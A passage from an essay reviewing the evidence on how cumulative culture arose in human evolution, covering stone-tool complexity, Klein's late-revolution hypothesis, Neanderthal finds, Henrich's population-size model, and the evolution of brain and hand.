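Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, go further and doubt that researchers have established any general rise in technological complexity. They found nine definitions of complexity in the literature, including ones based on the number of parts in a tool, the difficulty of learning to make it and the length of its shortest description. A tool can be complex by one definition and simple by another. An automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is easier to use. The wooden spears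 from Schöningen in Germany are each a single piece and fairly easy to make, but hunting with one takes great skill and knowledge of the prey.

Paige's dissertation illustrates the problem. Besides counting the steps in making individual tools, Paige counted how many of 21 kinds of tool and core appeared in each of 1,195 assemblages. The highest number in any assemblage was 8 about 1.25 million years ago, 12 about 500,000 years ago and 17 about 200,000 years ago. Both measures rose during the Middle Pleistocene. Afterwards the step counts kept rising, but no assemblage contained more than 17 kinds, even in the Holocene.

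Vaesen and Houkes also point out that anyone who claims technology has become too complex for one individual to invent must specify that limit. Paige and Perreault did so, using the same measure across 3.3 million years. But their sample doesn't represent human technology as a whole, which Vaesen and Houkes also require. According to Emory University (2021), Dietrich Stout and colleagues have developed a different measure, based on the movements people make when they produce and use Stone Age tools. Researchers could use a measure like this to test whether the rise after 600,000 years ago depends on measuring complexity by counting techniques.

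### Handles, glue and planned flakes

Hafting, or fixing a stone to a handle or shaft, is evidence largely independent of the procedural unit counts, because the list of units covers little of it. The list includes the use of asphalt and the shaping of a stone's base to fit a handle, but not cutting the shaft, preparing other adhesives or binding the parts together. A stone spear point might therefore score the same as a similar hand-held tool, even though the spear's maker had to know much more.

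Colagè and d'Errico date simple hafting to about 500,000 years ago and tools with several hafted parts to about 200,000. The maker of a hafted tool has to prepare its parts separately, so a learner who watches only the final assembly will miss most of the work. O'Madagain and Tomasello use the stone-tipped spear to date cumulative culture, and they also count the hard-to-make stone tools of the late Acheulean as evidence for it. The dates fit Paige and Perreault's conclusion reasonably well. But hafting also gave makers a reason to produce new kinds of points and blades, so it could have sped up the growth in stone techniques without any change in the capacity for cumulative culture.

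Levallois flaking may have developed from handaxe-making through smaller changes. At Jaljulia, makers sometimes struck one large, planned flake from the face of a handaxe. Rosenberg-Yefet and colleagues note that such pieces occur at many Acheulean sites and interpret them as evidence of cumulative culture. A handaxe already has the domed faces that a Levallois core needs, so the first Levallois makers had less to invent than the number of steps in the technique suggests. Some of these pieces may only be old handaxes reused as a source of flakes, but that reuse could have led makers to the idea of Levallois flaking.

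A sudden change in one region can also be misleading. *With Impressions Chosen from Another Time* (Carpentieri, Moncel and colleagues, 2023) describes how handaxes and similar tools appeared in western Europe about 700,000 to 670,000 years ago, with no transitional assemblages from that time. Archaeologists have linked this "abrupt" appearance to major changes in cognition. But hominins in Africa had made handaxes for a million years by then, and an earlier Spanish site is about 900,000 to 1 million years old. The arrival of new people, or of a technique from elsewhere, would explain the European evidence without any change in how hominins thought.

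### Telling a step from a slope

Paige and Perreault agree with Colagè and d'Errico that hominin skills became considerably more complex during the Middle Pleistocene. Colagè and d'Errico describe their results as broadly in line with Paige and Perreault's study of stone tools. The two pairs disagree less about the pace than their conclusions suggest, because the number of techniques could have risen rapidly while teaching changed gradually.

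The most useful new evidence would be detailed descriptions of tool-making between about 1.2 million and 400,000 years ago, particularly from Asia. If complexity rose gradually, sequences of eight, nine and ten units should appear in roughly that order over several hundred thousand years. If it jumped, most of the longer sequences should appear within a short time, in many regions and for unrelated kinds of tools. Researchers could then test whether a smoothly rising growth rate or a sudden change fits the data better, allowing for dating errors. With only a dozen sequences older than 800,000 years, both would probably fit.

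The baseline is the weakest part of the argument, and experiments could replace it. Researchers could give volunteers stone and a reason to make complex tools, then let them work for months instead of hours without showing them how. If some volunteers invented Levallois flaking, a technique with seven or more units would no longer be evidence of cumulative culture. If none got beyond six units, the case for a date around 600,000 years ago would be stronger. Researchers could also test whether the gradual trend in teaching is real by having people score the techniques without knowing their age.

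## Was there a later revolution, and did it lie in minds or in populations?

Art, ornaments and new kinds of tools became much more common after about 50,000 years ago, but probably not because the human mind suddenly changed. People in Africa had made many of the same things tens of thousands of years earlier, and in several cases they later stopped. Changes in how many people could learn from one another would explain this pattern better, but archaeologists have little direct evidence that populations grew before the new objects appeared.

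### Klein's case for a change in the brain

The archaeologist Richard Klein is the best-known defender of a late revolution. In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (Klein, 1995), he lists ten signs of modern behaviour that he thinks archaeologists can detect only from 50,000 to 40,000 years ago onward. They include undeniable art, standardised bone tools, fishing, elaborate graves and settlement of the coldest parts of Eurasia. The list also includes tools that vary much more between regions and change faster than before.

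Klein argues that bodies and tools both changed slowly until about 50,000 years ago, when culture accelerated while the skeleton hardly changed. He infers that people had gained a new ability to innovate. Brains had already reached about their present size more than 150,000 years ago, so he thinks their internal organisation changed, possibly in a way that allowed rapid speech. In a paper from 2000, excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), he attributes the change to a "selectively advantageous genetic mutation".

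Other archaeologists suggest that people already had the capacity and began to use it after some social or technological change. Klein objects that this doesn't explain why society or technology changed so suddenly. In the threshold models, a slow rise in population or contact can produce a sudden upturn, which answers his objection.

Klein accepts that his explanation is very hard to test, since fossil skulls reveal little about how a brain was organised. Genetic evidence hasn't supported it so far. Researchers once linked the idea to a variant of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech, but American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* notes that the variant was later found in Neanderthal DNA. Against Klein, *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* suggests that even a genetic change of the right age might have resulted from new ways of life rather than caused them.

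### Objects that came and went

In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the revolution looked sudden because archaeologists had relied too heavily on Europe, where modern humans arrived with many of the new techniques already developed. In Africa, blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance trade appear tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people there had gradually assembled modern behaviour.

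Most of the dates below come from the review in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025).

| Kind of object | Before 50,000 years ago | Later examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment | Ochre in Kenya about 295,000 years ago and Zambia about 260,000 | Paintings of wild pigs in Sulawesi, Indonesia, about 45,500 years ago |
| Ornaments | Pierced shells in North Africa at least 142,000 years ago, the Levant about 120,000 and southern Africa 80,000 to 70,000 | Polished ostrich-eggshell beads in Africa and China |
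| Carving | A single engraved shell in Java, 540,000 to 440,000 years ago | Ivory figures in Germany, about 35,000 years ago |
| Bone points | Barbed points at Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 155,000 to 90,000 years ago | Standardised bone tools at many sites |

Some early techniques lasted only a few thousand years. *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) describes a South African site, Varsche Rivier, where people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way to work small cores. They did this from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago. Afterwards, the tools there resembled those at other sites in the region.

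Some kinds of stone points and blades also appeared and then disappeared. *Ages for the Middle Stone Age of Southern Africa* (Jacobs et al., 2008) dated two toolmaking traditions at nine sites. Still Bay toolmakers made fine leaf-shaped points about 72,000 years ago. Howiesons Poort toolmakers made small blunt-backed blades, probably for hafting, from about 65,000 to 60,000 years ago. Each tradition lasted 5,000 years or less, with a gap of about 7,000 years between them. Other researchers have given some of the layers containing these tools much older dates.

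Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reject both a single revolution and a steady accumulation across Africa. They find that innovations began at different times in different regions and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of stasis. Their explanation places the threshold in populations rather than minds. They argue that people had similar cognitive abilities throughout but used them differently, and that populations took many millennia to reach the "critical mass" needed for the ratchet effect.

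A sudden mental change might have happened earlier than Klein thinks. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* dates the start of additive change to about 100,000 years ago, roughly 100,000 years after anatomically modern humans appeared. It cites mixed pigments, shell ornaments and, by about 80,000 years ago, geometric engravings at Blombos Cave in South Africa. But an earlier date doesn't explain why so many innovations later disappeared.

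Klein replies that some early finds may have slipped down from younger layers and others may be accidents that look like art. He accepts only fairly large numbers of patterned objects from well-documented layers. The rule is sensible for a lone engraved shell, but it works less well against shell beads from several regions. Even in 1995, Klein considered the Katanda points perhaps the most serious obstacle to his account. He also saw a problem in possible evidence that people had reached Australia by 60,000 years ago, which would have required crossing at least 80 kilometres of open sea.

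### Did Neanderthals have the same capacity?

Neanderthals can help test Klein's hypothesis. Their lineage separated from ours 700,000 to 400,000 years ago, so they couldn't have inherited a mutation that arose in Africa 50,000 years ago. If they did the things Klein attributes to that mutation, those things didn't require it.

In October 2026 Palmira Saladié and colleagues reported wooden objects from Abric Romaní, a Neanderthal site near Barcelona. The objects come from 16 layers between 62,000 and 40,000 years old, according to Popular Archeology's *Wooden artifacts and imprints show a substantial role for Neanderthal woodworking*. Calcium carbonate encrusted the wood, which then rotted and left impressions in the rock. Some impressions are so detailed that researchers can see the wood's cells.

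Cockerill (2026) reports in *Archaeologists Uncover Unprecedented Evidence of Neanderthal Woodworking Skills* that a team found 597 wood imprints, 13 of which are clearly modified objects. The finds include two spears, a tripod, possible digging sticks, and poles that may have supported a shelter. Four pieces of charred bark may have served as trays or food containers. The team also found a club, whose only possible parallel in the prehistoric record is from Kalambo Falls in Zambia, about 400,000 years ago.

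The wooden objects show that Neanderthals had a wider range of technology than their stone tools suggest. They are weaker evidence about cumulative culture, since hominins had made wooden spears and digging sticks at least 400,000 years ago. Thirteen objects spread over about 22,000 years are also too few to show whether later Neanderthals improved on earlier designs. Klein's list includes the oldest indisputable structures but no spears or clubs, so the poles would count against him if they were used for shelters.

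The Grotte du Renne, a cave in France, is more directly relevant. Excavators there found shaped bone tools, pendants, traces of what were probably huts, and three teeth that look Neanderthal. The artefacts belong to the Châtelperronian, a toolmaking tradition that Klein dates to sometime between 42,000 and 36,000 years ago, when modern humans were spreading through Europe. Klein is tempted to conclude that Neanderthals copied their new neighbours. That would mean they could learn modern techniques, and he admits he can't explain why they didn't adopt them more widely.

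Other finds are older or less closely tied to contact with modern humans. Neanderthals processed ochre at least 250,000 to 200,000 years ago and made tar adhesive about 200,000 years ago, although researchers disagree about how difficult the tar was to make. *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence about how Neanderthals at Shanidar Cave treated their dead. *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* (Maule, 2026) reports that Neanderthals and later *Homo sapiens* at a site in Turkey hunted in the same ways and had the same symbolic traditions.

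These finds make it unlikely that only our species could learn such skills, but they don't prove that Neanderthals could accumulate knowledge as fast as we can. A slower rate could reflect a difference in capacity or life in small, scattered groups.

### Why a small population might lose skills

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich modeled how population size affects skill. If all the learners in a group try to copy its best basket-maker, most will make a worse basket, but a few will make a better one through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them. A larger group is more likely to produce an exceptional learner.

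In Henrich's model, the average skill changes each generation by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *a* is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the best basket-maker's skill, *b* is the spread of learners' results, and *N* is the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided probability distribution Henrich used, in which results far above the most common one are more likely than results equally far below it.

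Average skill stays the same when the expression equals zero. Solving for *N* gives the critical population:

*N* = e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

The critical population is about 227 for a skill with an *a*/*b* of 6, and 616 for one with an *a*/*b* of 7. A group of 400 would therefore improve at the easier skill by about 0.57*b* per generation and get worse at the harder one by about 0.43*b*. In reality, the decline would probably stop once people had simplified the technique enough to copy it reliably.

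The formula also shows why the effects of better minds and larger populations are so hard to tell apart. Lowering *a*/*b* from 7 to 6 has the same effect as multiplying the population by about 2.7. A group of 400 could cross the threshold because its members became slightly better learners or because it merged with a neighbouring group, and the tools might look the same either way.

### From Tasmania to the Upper Palaeolithic

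Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, only a few thousand people lived there, and their toolkit was much simpler than the one used on the mainland. Henrich argued that Tasmanians had lost technologies such as bone tools, fishing equipment and warm clothing because they no longer had enough people to learn from, not because their capacity for culture had changed.

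Archaeologists have found old bone tools in Tasmania, so the loss of bone tools there is well supported. The evidence for some other losses is weaker, because Henrich inferred them partly from what mainlanders had. People may also have given up a technique because it was no longer worth the effort.

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model to many groups connected by migration. In their simulations, skills accumulated more readily when groups lived closer together or exchanged more members. They estimated from genetic data that Europe about 45,000 years ago had a population density similar to that of sub-Saharan Africa when signs of modern behaviour first appeared there. Their model could therefore explain why modern behaviour appeared at different times in different places without assuming any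 change in the mind.

It could also explain why innovations disappeared. If a drought scattered a population, people might lose their hardest techniques and need thousands of years to develop them again.

But a link between population and technology doesn't show which came first. Better fishing and hunting can feed more people, and Klein lists higher population density as one of the results of modern behaviour. Genetic estimates of ancient population sizes are rarely precise enough to determine the order.

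In *Archaeological shellfish size and later human evolution in Africa* (2013), Klein and Teresa Steele tested whether population growth came before the early beads and engravings. When more people gather shellfish, fewer of the animals live long enough to grow large. Shells from South Africa's Middle Stone Age were consistently larger than those from the Later Stone Age, so Klein and Steele concluded that there had been fewer people in the earlier period. On their reading, population growth can't explain the early beads and engravings. It could still have contributed to the later abundance of art. However, shell size depends on how heavily people used a stretch of coast, and is weak evidence of how often they met people from elsewhere.

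### Experiments and objections

In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had volunteers play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The volunteers saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over a series of rounds while able to learn from others in their group. Larger groups were better at preserving both skills and made more improvements.

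In a later experiment, Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partly connected groups produced more complex solutions than fully connected ones. When everyone can see the best solution so far, they tend to copy it and explore the same path. Separate subgroups develop different solutions, which they can combine when they meet. So cumulative culture may develop best when groups have some separation as well as contact.

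A group of 16 is far smaller than any prehistoric population, but Henrich's formula uses the logarithm of *N*, so the effect depends on the ratio between group sizes. Going from 2 learners to 16 should have the same effect as going from 227 to about 1,800. The experiments support this mechanism in modern volunteers over a few hours, but they can't establish that it caused any particular change in the archaeological record.

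In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued that the models work only under implausible conditions, particularly that learners seek out the most skilled person. Many people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. If every learner did so, average skill in Henrich's model would change by −*a* + 0.577*b* whatever the population size. They also cited studies of living hunter-gatherers in which population size didn't predict toolkit complexity.

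The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, modelled techniques whose parts affect one another, as the shape of a spear point affects how well it fits the shaft. They compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. The larger population did consistently better when techniques were simple and people copied accurately. When techniques had many interacting parts, the larger population still tended to produce the best-performing individuals but did not consistently accumulate more improvements.

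Querbes and colleagues give two reasons for this. The best individuals stood out less from everyone else, so learners often copied worse ones. Copying mistakes also undid earlier progress, because one mistake can spoil parts the learner copied correctly. A learner who copies 50 elements with a 1% chance of error in each has a 39.5% chance of making at least one mistake.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied to the 2016 critique by arguing that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which may differ greatly from the size of one community. A small group with many visitors could maintain more skills than a large isolated one, so a comparison that ignores contact is a poor test of the theory.

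Those who attribute the revolution to populations could point to Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), who studied ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations generally had more kinds of fishing tools. Malekula had 13 kinds for about 1,100 people, while Hawaii had 71 for about 275,000. But there were clear exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 19 kinds for about 8,000 people, while Tikopia had 22 for about 1,500.

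The reply answers the objection about living hunter-gatherers better than the one about parents. Population size matters only if at least some learners can choose from a wider group of teachers, so the evidence on whom people learn from is central to the dispute. Emphasizing contact also makes the theory harder to test in prehistory, because archaeologists can count sites more easily than they can measure contact between people.

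### Twenty toolmakers or three hundred

Studies of living hunter-gatherers suggest how large such a group could have been. According to Migliano and Vinicius, a male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools during his life, whereas a hunter-gatherer sees more than 300 people do so. If we use these figures for *N* in Henrich's formula, the hardest skill a population could maintain would have an *a*/*b* of about 3.6 with 20 models and 6.3 with 300. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes that all learners can choose the same model.

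Hunter-gatherers meet so many people because the people in their camps keep changing. In the societies that Migliano and Vinicius discuss, families move every 16 days on average, from every 6 days among the Ache of South America to every 63 days among one Kalahari group. Unrelated families live together for a while and then join other camps. Several camps form a larger network, so a skill that one camp loses can survive in another.

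In the Kalahari, a person may have up to 15 exchange partners, living up to 160 kilometres away, and visits to them also spread skills. About 70% of personal possessions came from such exchanges. Chimpanzee communities have much less contact with each other, mostly through females who move to a new community once and stay for life.

Migliano and Vinicius think this way of life favoured teaching and accurate copying. People living among tolerant, fairly equal companions can watch skilled workers closely, while a low-ranking chimpanzee may not dare to approach one. Networks also let people combine inventions from different places. Early humans used pigments and controlled fire long before 100,000 years ago, and gathered shellfish by about 164,000 years ago. By about 100,000 years ago, people had combined these in ochre-processing kits that used materials from several sources.

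The prehistoric evidence for such networks is patchy. Early *Homo sapiens* moved some obsidian more than 160 kilometres, which fits regional contact, but one group could also have carried it all the way. Ostrich-eggshell beads from about 33,000 years ago are better evidence. Their chemistry shows that they came from different environments, and the pattern resembles modern Kalahari exchange. But today's hunter-gatherers are modern people with their own histories, so we can't assume that ancient networks worked the same way.

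Large networks do not require a particular kind of brain either. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar has argued that brain size limits how many relationships a primate can manage. Sterelny and Hiscock reply that names, stories, clothing and agreed social roles help people keep track of far more. If so, culture can enlarge the network people learn from, and the larger network can then support more culture. This feedback could speed up cultural accumulation while inherited ability stayed the same.

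### How much of a forager's life would survive?

The debate over late bursts relies on archaeologists being able to recognise modern minds from the objects people left behind. To test this, Stibbard-Hawkes studied the belongings of three African hunter-gatherer groups whose minds are as modern as anyone's: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. He used unusually complete inventories, most of them from the 1970s or earlier, and added his own observations of the Hadza.

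The inventories contain 256 kinds of artefact, made of 362 components and 48 materials. If we leave out traded materials such as iron, few artefacts have parts that are likely to last. Tools for processing materials and preparing food survive best. Symbolic objects often disappear, as the Hadza's unfired clay dolls and the Mbuti's decorated bark cloth normally would.

Stibbard-Hawkes warns against treating a lack of artifacts as evidence that early humans lacked an ability, and against assuming that they were mentally primitive until someone proves otherwise.

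The three groups also differ from one another in what they own and which materials they use, partly because of where they live and how often they move. A future archaeologist could mistake these practical differences for differences in intelligence.

In *Beyond the binary*, one of the published commentaries on his article, Liu and Stout (2025) welcome the new data but question some of his conclusions. They want archaeologists to stop dividing minds into modern and premodern, and to combine several kinds of evidence to estimate how probable each explanation is.

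This approach shows when missing objects count as evidence. Suppose a group with modern minds had a 5% chance of leaving a recognisable symbolic object at any one site. If archaeologists excavated 50 independent sites and found nothing, that would be fairly surprising, with a probability of about 8%. If the chance per site were only 1%, they would find nothing 61% of the time. Data like Stibbard-Hawkes's can help estimate these chances.

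Neighbouring groups share customs, so the sites would not really be independent. A whole region might have preferred feathers and body paint to beads for thousands of years. But as Kelly, Mackie and Kandel concluded, preservation alone can't explain the later rise in symbolic objects. Stibbard-Hawkes notes that the three researchers still place the capacity for culture much earlier, between 195,000 and 130,000 years ago.

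### What a late burst can reveal about capacity

A burst of new objects can appear long after people become able to make them. If people made shell beads 142,000 years ago, they already had whatever ability this requires, even if their descendants later stopped making them.

To show that people could build up knowledge over many generations, archaeologists need techniques that depend on earlier ones, such as the ochre kits or hafted tools. A single bead is not enough. These techniques also appeared well before 50,000 years ago, so if one decisive change in the brain made cumulative culture possible, it probably happened earlier than Klein proposed. A smaller, later change could still have made people better at it.

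The strongest remaining argument for a late mental change is that the cultural growth after 50,000 years ago lasted, while several earlier African bursts faded. But a population that grew past a critical size, or joined a larger network, should also stop losing its skills. To separate these explanations, archaeologists would need to measure population and contact independently of art and tools, and date any rise in them precisely enough to see whether it preceded the cultural growth. If innovation increased across many regions without a rise in population or contact, a mental change would become more plausible, though it would still need evidence of changes in the brain and genes at about the right time.

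## Did the brain, the hand and the genes change in steps?

Hominin brain size increased mostly within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones, though the increase may have paused for long periods. Researchers have found no single change in the brain, the hand or the genes that could have started cumulative culture on its own.

Fossils and genomes provide evidence about capacity that doesn't depend on which tools survived. But neither measures the ability to learn from others, and fossils don't preserve the brain's wiring.

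### Growth within species

Average brain size can rise because brains get larger over time within each species, or because larger-brained species replace smaller-brained ones. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated the two using the braincase volumes of 285 hominins from the past 7 million years. Because many of the fossils' ages, body masses and relationships are uncertain, they built 1,000 versions of the dataset from plausible values and analysed them with 1,000 possible family trees. They counted an effect only if it was statistically significant in at least 95% of the runs.

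Within species, later individuals had larger brains. Later species also had larger brains than earlier ones, but brain size between species followed body mass, and a species' average date had no significant effect once the model accounted for body mass and ancestry. The researchers suggest that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and that new species kept those gains as their bodies got bigger. The number of times a lineage had split had no significant effect either, which counts against the idea that brains jumped in size whenever a new species formed.

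Brains also grew faster in later species. *Australopithecus africanus* changed little, *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens* changed more quickly, and Neanderthals changed fastest.

The weakest part of the data is body mass. Püschel and colleagues had no estimate for 184 of the 285 individuals, so they drew one at random from the range for the species. Random values tend to hide any real link between brain and body size within a species, so some of the apparent brain growth could reflect growing bodies. But another way of filling the gaps gave the same result, and the link is also weak within living primate species. More fundamentally, a straight line fitted to each species can't distinguish steady growth from a few short bursts.

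### Bursts and pauses

Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that each hominin species stayed much the same, and that average brain size rose because the larger-brained species did better. But Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, attributed 64% of the increase to brains getting larger within lineages if they recognised many species, and 88% if they recognised fewer. Species turnover mattered most around 2 million years ago, when *Homo* appeared and several smaller-brained species disappeared.

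Other researchers still see a jump at the origin of *Homo*. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) places a steep upturn in relative brain size about 2.5 million years ago. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 skulls and found two periods of growth separated by stasis:

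- 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago: little change
- 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago: growth
- 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago: little change
- 700,000 to 10,000 years ago: growth

The first period of growth includes the estimated origin of the Acheulean, and the second begins shortly before the rise in tool complexity that Paige and Perreault identified. But the boundaries depend on which stretch of the record Gingerich tested. The second period of growth could begin as early as 1.1 million years ago, or the stasis before it could last until 400,000 years ago.

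The pattern also depends on how finely he divided time. He grouped the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years because their dates are about that precise. With intervals of 50,000 years, the periods of growth looked like random change. With intervals of 200,000 years, the periods of growth still looked like growth, but the periods of stasis looked like random change.

A real jump could have happened within intervals this long. The whole increase since 3.2 million years ago is about 13 times the standard deviation of brain size among people today. Gingerich estimated that brain size typically changes by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. If every change had been upwards, the increase would have taken only about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years.

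The growth around 2 million years ago may partly reflect larger bodies, since Gingerich measured absolute brain size. Gardner, Püschel and colleagues (2026), in *Competing models of hominin body size evolution*, found strong evidence for a marked rise in body mass in later *Homo*. A larger body usually comes with a larger brain, but this does not necessarily improve learning. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), brain growth was closely linked to body weight at first and became more independent of it in the past 500,000 years.

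Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether natural selection steadily favoured larger brains. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared six models of how the shape and size of the braincase changed. For the main change in shape leading to *Homo sapiens*, the random-walk model received 96% of the statistical support, and the model of steady selection in one direction received less than 4%. In a random walk, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, but a trait can still end up far from where it started.

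Hubbe and Harvati's method penalises complicated models, and they had only six groups of skulls for this lineage, the earliest of which contained two skulls. They accept that they may have had too little data to detect rapid change separated by stasis. When they left out the earliest group from the Neanderthal lineage, or merged the Neanderthals into one group, a model with this pattern was among the best supported.

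Brains and tools didn't change on the same schedule. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, point out that brains began to grow more than a million years before the number of steps in tool-making rose much. Makers got sharply more cutting edge from each kilogram of stone between the Oldowan and the Middle Palaeolithic, but then the gains levelled off. The difference in timing makes brain size a poor guide to when knowledge began to accumulate, though brains and techniques could still have responded to a common cause at different speeds.

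### Small brains and round brains

Some late hominins had very small brains. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago and made tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, about the size of an *Australopithecus* brain. *Homo naledi*, in South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, compared with roughly 1,350 to 1,500 in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. According to Key, archaeologists have not yet linked any tools to *Homo naledi*. The finds from Flores show that hominins could make tools without a large brain, but they do not show that hominins with small brains could keep improving those tools over many generations.

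Brain shape may be more informative, because it could reflect how the brain is organised. People today have unusually round braincases. Until recently this roundness seemed to have appeared suddenly, and *Functional craniology and brain evolution* (2014) reported no extinct group with an intermediate shape.

Simon Neubauer and colleagues used X-ray scans to examine the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), they report that the brain's size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but that its shape changed gradually afterwards. Only skulls less than about 35,000 years old fall within today's range of shapes, according to *From fossils to mind* (2023).

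The case for gradual change is weaker than it seems because the skull sample has a gap of almost 80,000 years. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the skulls are 120,000 to 115,000 years old, and the next oldest is about 36,000 years old. Klein's proposed mutation falls within this gap, during which brain shape could have changed either slowly or quickly. How much a rounder brain affects learning is also unknown.

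### Which parts of the hand came first?

Hand bones can show how much hominins depended on tools, but not how well they learned. The features that suit human hands to toolmaking appeared at different times.

A thumb that is long compared with the fingers makes it easier to pinch a flake firmly. Key thinks the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably had this, so it didn't evolve for stone tools. Humans also have a separate muscle, which chimpanzees lack, that bends the tip of the thumb forcefully. Some of the earliest hominins probably had it long before the first known flakes.

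The Acheulean may also be linked to a small projection on the hand bone at the base of the middle finger, which keeps the joint stable under heavy loads. The oldest known example is on a *Homo erectus* bone about 1.42 million years old. The projection would have helped hominins grip a handaxe, so they may have needed it before they could make large tools. Or they may have made handaxes first, and natural selection then favoured hands that could cope with the strain. The oldest handaxes are more than 300,000 years older than the bone, which seems to favour the second explanation. But archaeologists have so few *Homo erectus* hand bones that the projection could easily have evolved much earlier than this bone.

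Experiments support the idea that tool use could have shaped the hand. People with stronger grips and longer fingers use stone flakes more efficiently, so similar differences among early hominins could have affected survival.

### How culture and genes can speed each other up

In gene-culture coevolution, culture changes which genes natural selection favours, and the resulting traits then change culture. The best-documented examples are recent. After people began herding animals for milk, for instance, genes that let adults digest it became common in several populations. For stone tools, the process might have worked like this:

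1. A group learns to butcher carcasses with sharp flakes and gets more food.
2. Individuals who learn the skill faster, or have better hands for it, benefit most and leave more offspring.
3. Over many generations, the average member of the group gets better at making and using tools. The group comes to rely on them and can master harder techniques.
4. The harder techniques increase the advantage of learning well, so selection for it continues.

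Diet may have strengthened the loop. Brains need a lot of energy, and the gut seems to have shrunk around 2 million years ago. In Key's version of an older hypothesis, tools gave hominins richer food that needed less digestion, and this freed energy for a larger brain, which made more complex foraging possible.

A made-up example shows how such a loop accelerates. Suppose ability and knowledge both start at 1, and every 100,000 years each grows by a tenth of the other's value. Both reach 2.6 after a million years, 6.7 after two million and 17.4 after three million. The third million years adds almost seven times as much as the first, although no special mutation occurred and the rule never changed. If each had instead grown by a fixed 0.1 every 100,000 years, both would have reached only 4 after three million years.

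Feedback can also involve a threshold. In the model by Muthukrishna and colleagues, feedback began only under a narrow range of conditions. Püschel and colleagues point out that the accelerating brain growth they found fits a feedback loop. But the other half of the loop could have been social life or language as well as technology.

Ben‐Dor and Barkai argue that a problem of fixed size can't explain why a trait kept changing for 2 million years, so the problem must have grown, as it would if each generation had more to learn. They class a single brain mutation as a threshold explanation, which could account for one transition but not the whole trend.

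Brains may also have grown without natural selection favouring brain size itself. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a model that reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains grew because brain size was genetically linked to the number of ovarian follicles late in development, and that number affects fertility. The link arose only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and what seems to be cumulative culture. If the model is right, culture could have driven brain growth, but larger brains would not show that selection had favoured greater intelligence.

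Culture can slow biological change too. Mika, Lierenz and colleagues (2023), in *Hafted technologies likely reduced stone tool-related selective pressures*, tested 420 replica stone knives with handles. Users with stronger grips or longer thumbs did not cut significantly more efficiently, although they had in experiments with hand-held flakes. Once people used handles, they could use a stone edge more effectively without stronger grips or longer thumbs.

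### What happens in a toolmaker's brain?

Dietrich Stout, Erin Hecht and others have used brain imaging to investigate how toolmaking might have affected the brain. Key summarises three findings. Making Acheulean tools activates brain regions involved in language and in controlling movement. More skilled makers of these tools tend to have differently organised nerve fibres beneath a part of the left frontal lobe that is important for speech. Learning to make stone tools changes the connections between this part and a region further back that helps guide movement.

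Stout and colleagues also compared toolmakers' sequences of actions and found that later Acheulean toolmaking had a more complex structure than Oldowan flaking, with more of the nesting found in sentences. Together, these results make it plausible that selection for toolmaking also improved language, or that selection for language also improved toolmaking.

But the volunteers all had modern brains and already spoke a language. *Homo erectus* might have used other brain regions to make the same handaxe. Two skills can also use the same region without sharing an evolutionary history, because most regions do several jobs. The changes caused by training are not genetic, so children don't inherit them. These changes could still have mattered in evolution if some individuals' brains adapted to training more easily and natural selection favoured those individuals.

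Fossils allow a rough comparison of when brains and tools changed. According to Key, the frontal lobes didn't take on a more human-like form until after 1.7 million years ago, in *Homo erectus*. By then, hominins had been flaking stone for more than a million years and had probably begun making handaxes. This order suggests that the first stone tools didn't require the change in the frontal lobes, and that toolmaking could have contributed to it.

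### One gene or many?

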